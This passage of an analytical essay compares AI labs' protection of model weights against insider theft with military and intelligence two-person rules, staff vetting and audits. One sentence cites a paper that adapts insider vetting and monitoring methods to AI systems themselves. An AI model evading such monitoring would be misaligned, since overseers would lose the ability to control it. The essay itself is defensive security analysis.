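Labs have some advantages. Software can require a second approval for every request and record both names, whereas in the Navy somebody had to notice that a signature was missing from the log. The approver can be in another country, so a lab avoids most of the scheduling trouble that the two-combination safes caused. A lab can also fix a fault everywhere at once, while the NSA had to secure its data centers room by room. But one wrong setting can also switch off the rule everywhere, whereas a slack vault crew at TRW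 endangered only its own vault.

But labs know less about their staff than militaries and intelligence agencies do. *AI Security Priorities* compares the threats labs face to those facing defense contractors, including impostors who apply for remote jobs and foreign attempts to recruit employees. It sets out two remedies: extending government security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or doing tailored checks, for example for ties to foreign intelligence, without a formal clearance. Walker's history suggests that such checks might have limited value against someone who decides to steal only after being hired. A bigger gap may be that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A government may therefore know before the lab does that a foreign service is trying to recruit one of the lab's engineers.

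The military can also prosecute people for breaking a procedure, but a company can at most fire them. This difference may be small in practice. The missile officers who left a blast door open in 2013 received only administrative punishments, and employees who steal from AI companies can be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law. A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

Labs also change their systems far more often than a missile wing does. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees often modified the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where researchers test new models, and that the changes were not always checked for security problems. The company says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Frequent changes quickly make an audit out of date, so the measures in the example are worth collecting monthly.

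Leaders exert pressure in both settings, but labs have fewer people in a position to resist it. OpenAI employees told Frenkel and colleagues that the company's president, Greg Brockman, made many day-to-day security decisions together with its chief information security officer. A president who is also responsible for releasing products on time has conflicting duties, and software can't remove that conflict. General Power had a similar conflict in 1962. The public learned about the NSA's unlocked racks because Congress had asked an independent inspector general to look, whereas AI companies mostly choose their own auditors.

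AI labs face one risk that has no military precedent. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a lab's internal models can increase the harm a malicious employee can do. Prosecutors say Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The complexity of OpenAI's main code repository may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them. Boyce had to know which papers in the vault were worth photographing, whereas a dishonest lab employee can ask an AI model which documents matter.

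### Is the comparison fair?

The historical cases overstate how often two-person rules fail, because successes rarely leave a record. The table of discovery times probably leaves out some thieves caught on the first night, which makes the delays look too long. It also leaves out every undiscovered theft, which makes them look too short. There is no good way to tell which omission has the larger effect.

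This is a serious objection to any forecast of how often labs will lose weights. It is a weaker objection to predictions about the state of their controls, because some of the evidence comes from inspections of places with no known theft. For example, the Department of Defense Inspector General found the NSA's unlocked racks at sites other than the one in Hawaii where Snowden worked.

The missile cases come from military bureaucracies and are largely a poor guide to young technology companies, since lab staff don't work 24-hour shifts underground with one colleague and two keys. The TRW and CIA cases are more relevant. TRW was a private contractor, and the CIA group that lost its hacking tools let its developers run their own servers. The task force blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". NDTV describes OpenAI and Anthropic as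 trying to keep an open research culture for much the same reasons, to attract staff and encourage new ideas.

Casinos and diamond mines assume that some employees will steal, and design their controls accordingly. Bunn and Sagan contrast them with organizations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite, such as intelligence agencies. These organizations find it harder to accept that some of their staff will steal. This contrast is more useful here than the one between military and civilian organizations. AI labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so they seem closer to the agencies.

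People who write about AI security often draw nuclear comparisons, but they use them to make several different points. "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes how physicists argued in 1939 over whether to keep their fission results from the Nazis. That is a precedent for keeping discoveries secret, and it supports his view that labs treat security as "an afterthought". It offers little guidance on how to guard a file that hundreds of employees need for their work.

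Volkov and colleagues borrow more practical methods from nuclear energy and construction. They propose that outside auditors examine models in secure reading rooms and that researchers use locked-down computers. Both measures restrict what a person can carry away, so they would still help if a second approver had stopped paying attention. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) instead adapts government methods of vetting and monitoring staff for use on AI systems themselves. It also notes that Britain's protective security agency broadened its definition of an insider in 2023 to include everyone with access, not only those who misuse it or intend to. The new definition suits an audit better, because nobody can identify dishonest approvers in advance.

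*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) rejects the nuclear analogy, arguing that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" because anyone can distribute them instantly. It proposes regulating chips instead, since they are physical objects that an inspector can find. The argument concerns models whose developers publish the weights, which a two-person rule cannot protect. For weights that a lab keeps secret, the ease of distribution makes the rule more important, because no one can recover a leaked copy. It also suggests that the Navy's cipher keys are a closer precedent than its warheads. The paper still includes a form of multi-person control. To stop one government from abusing the chip controls, it would require several countries to agree before anyone could activate them.
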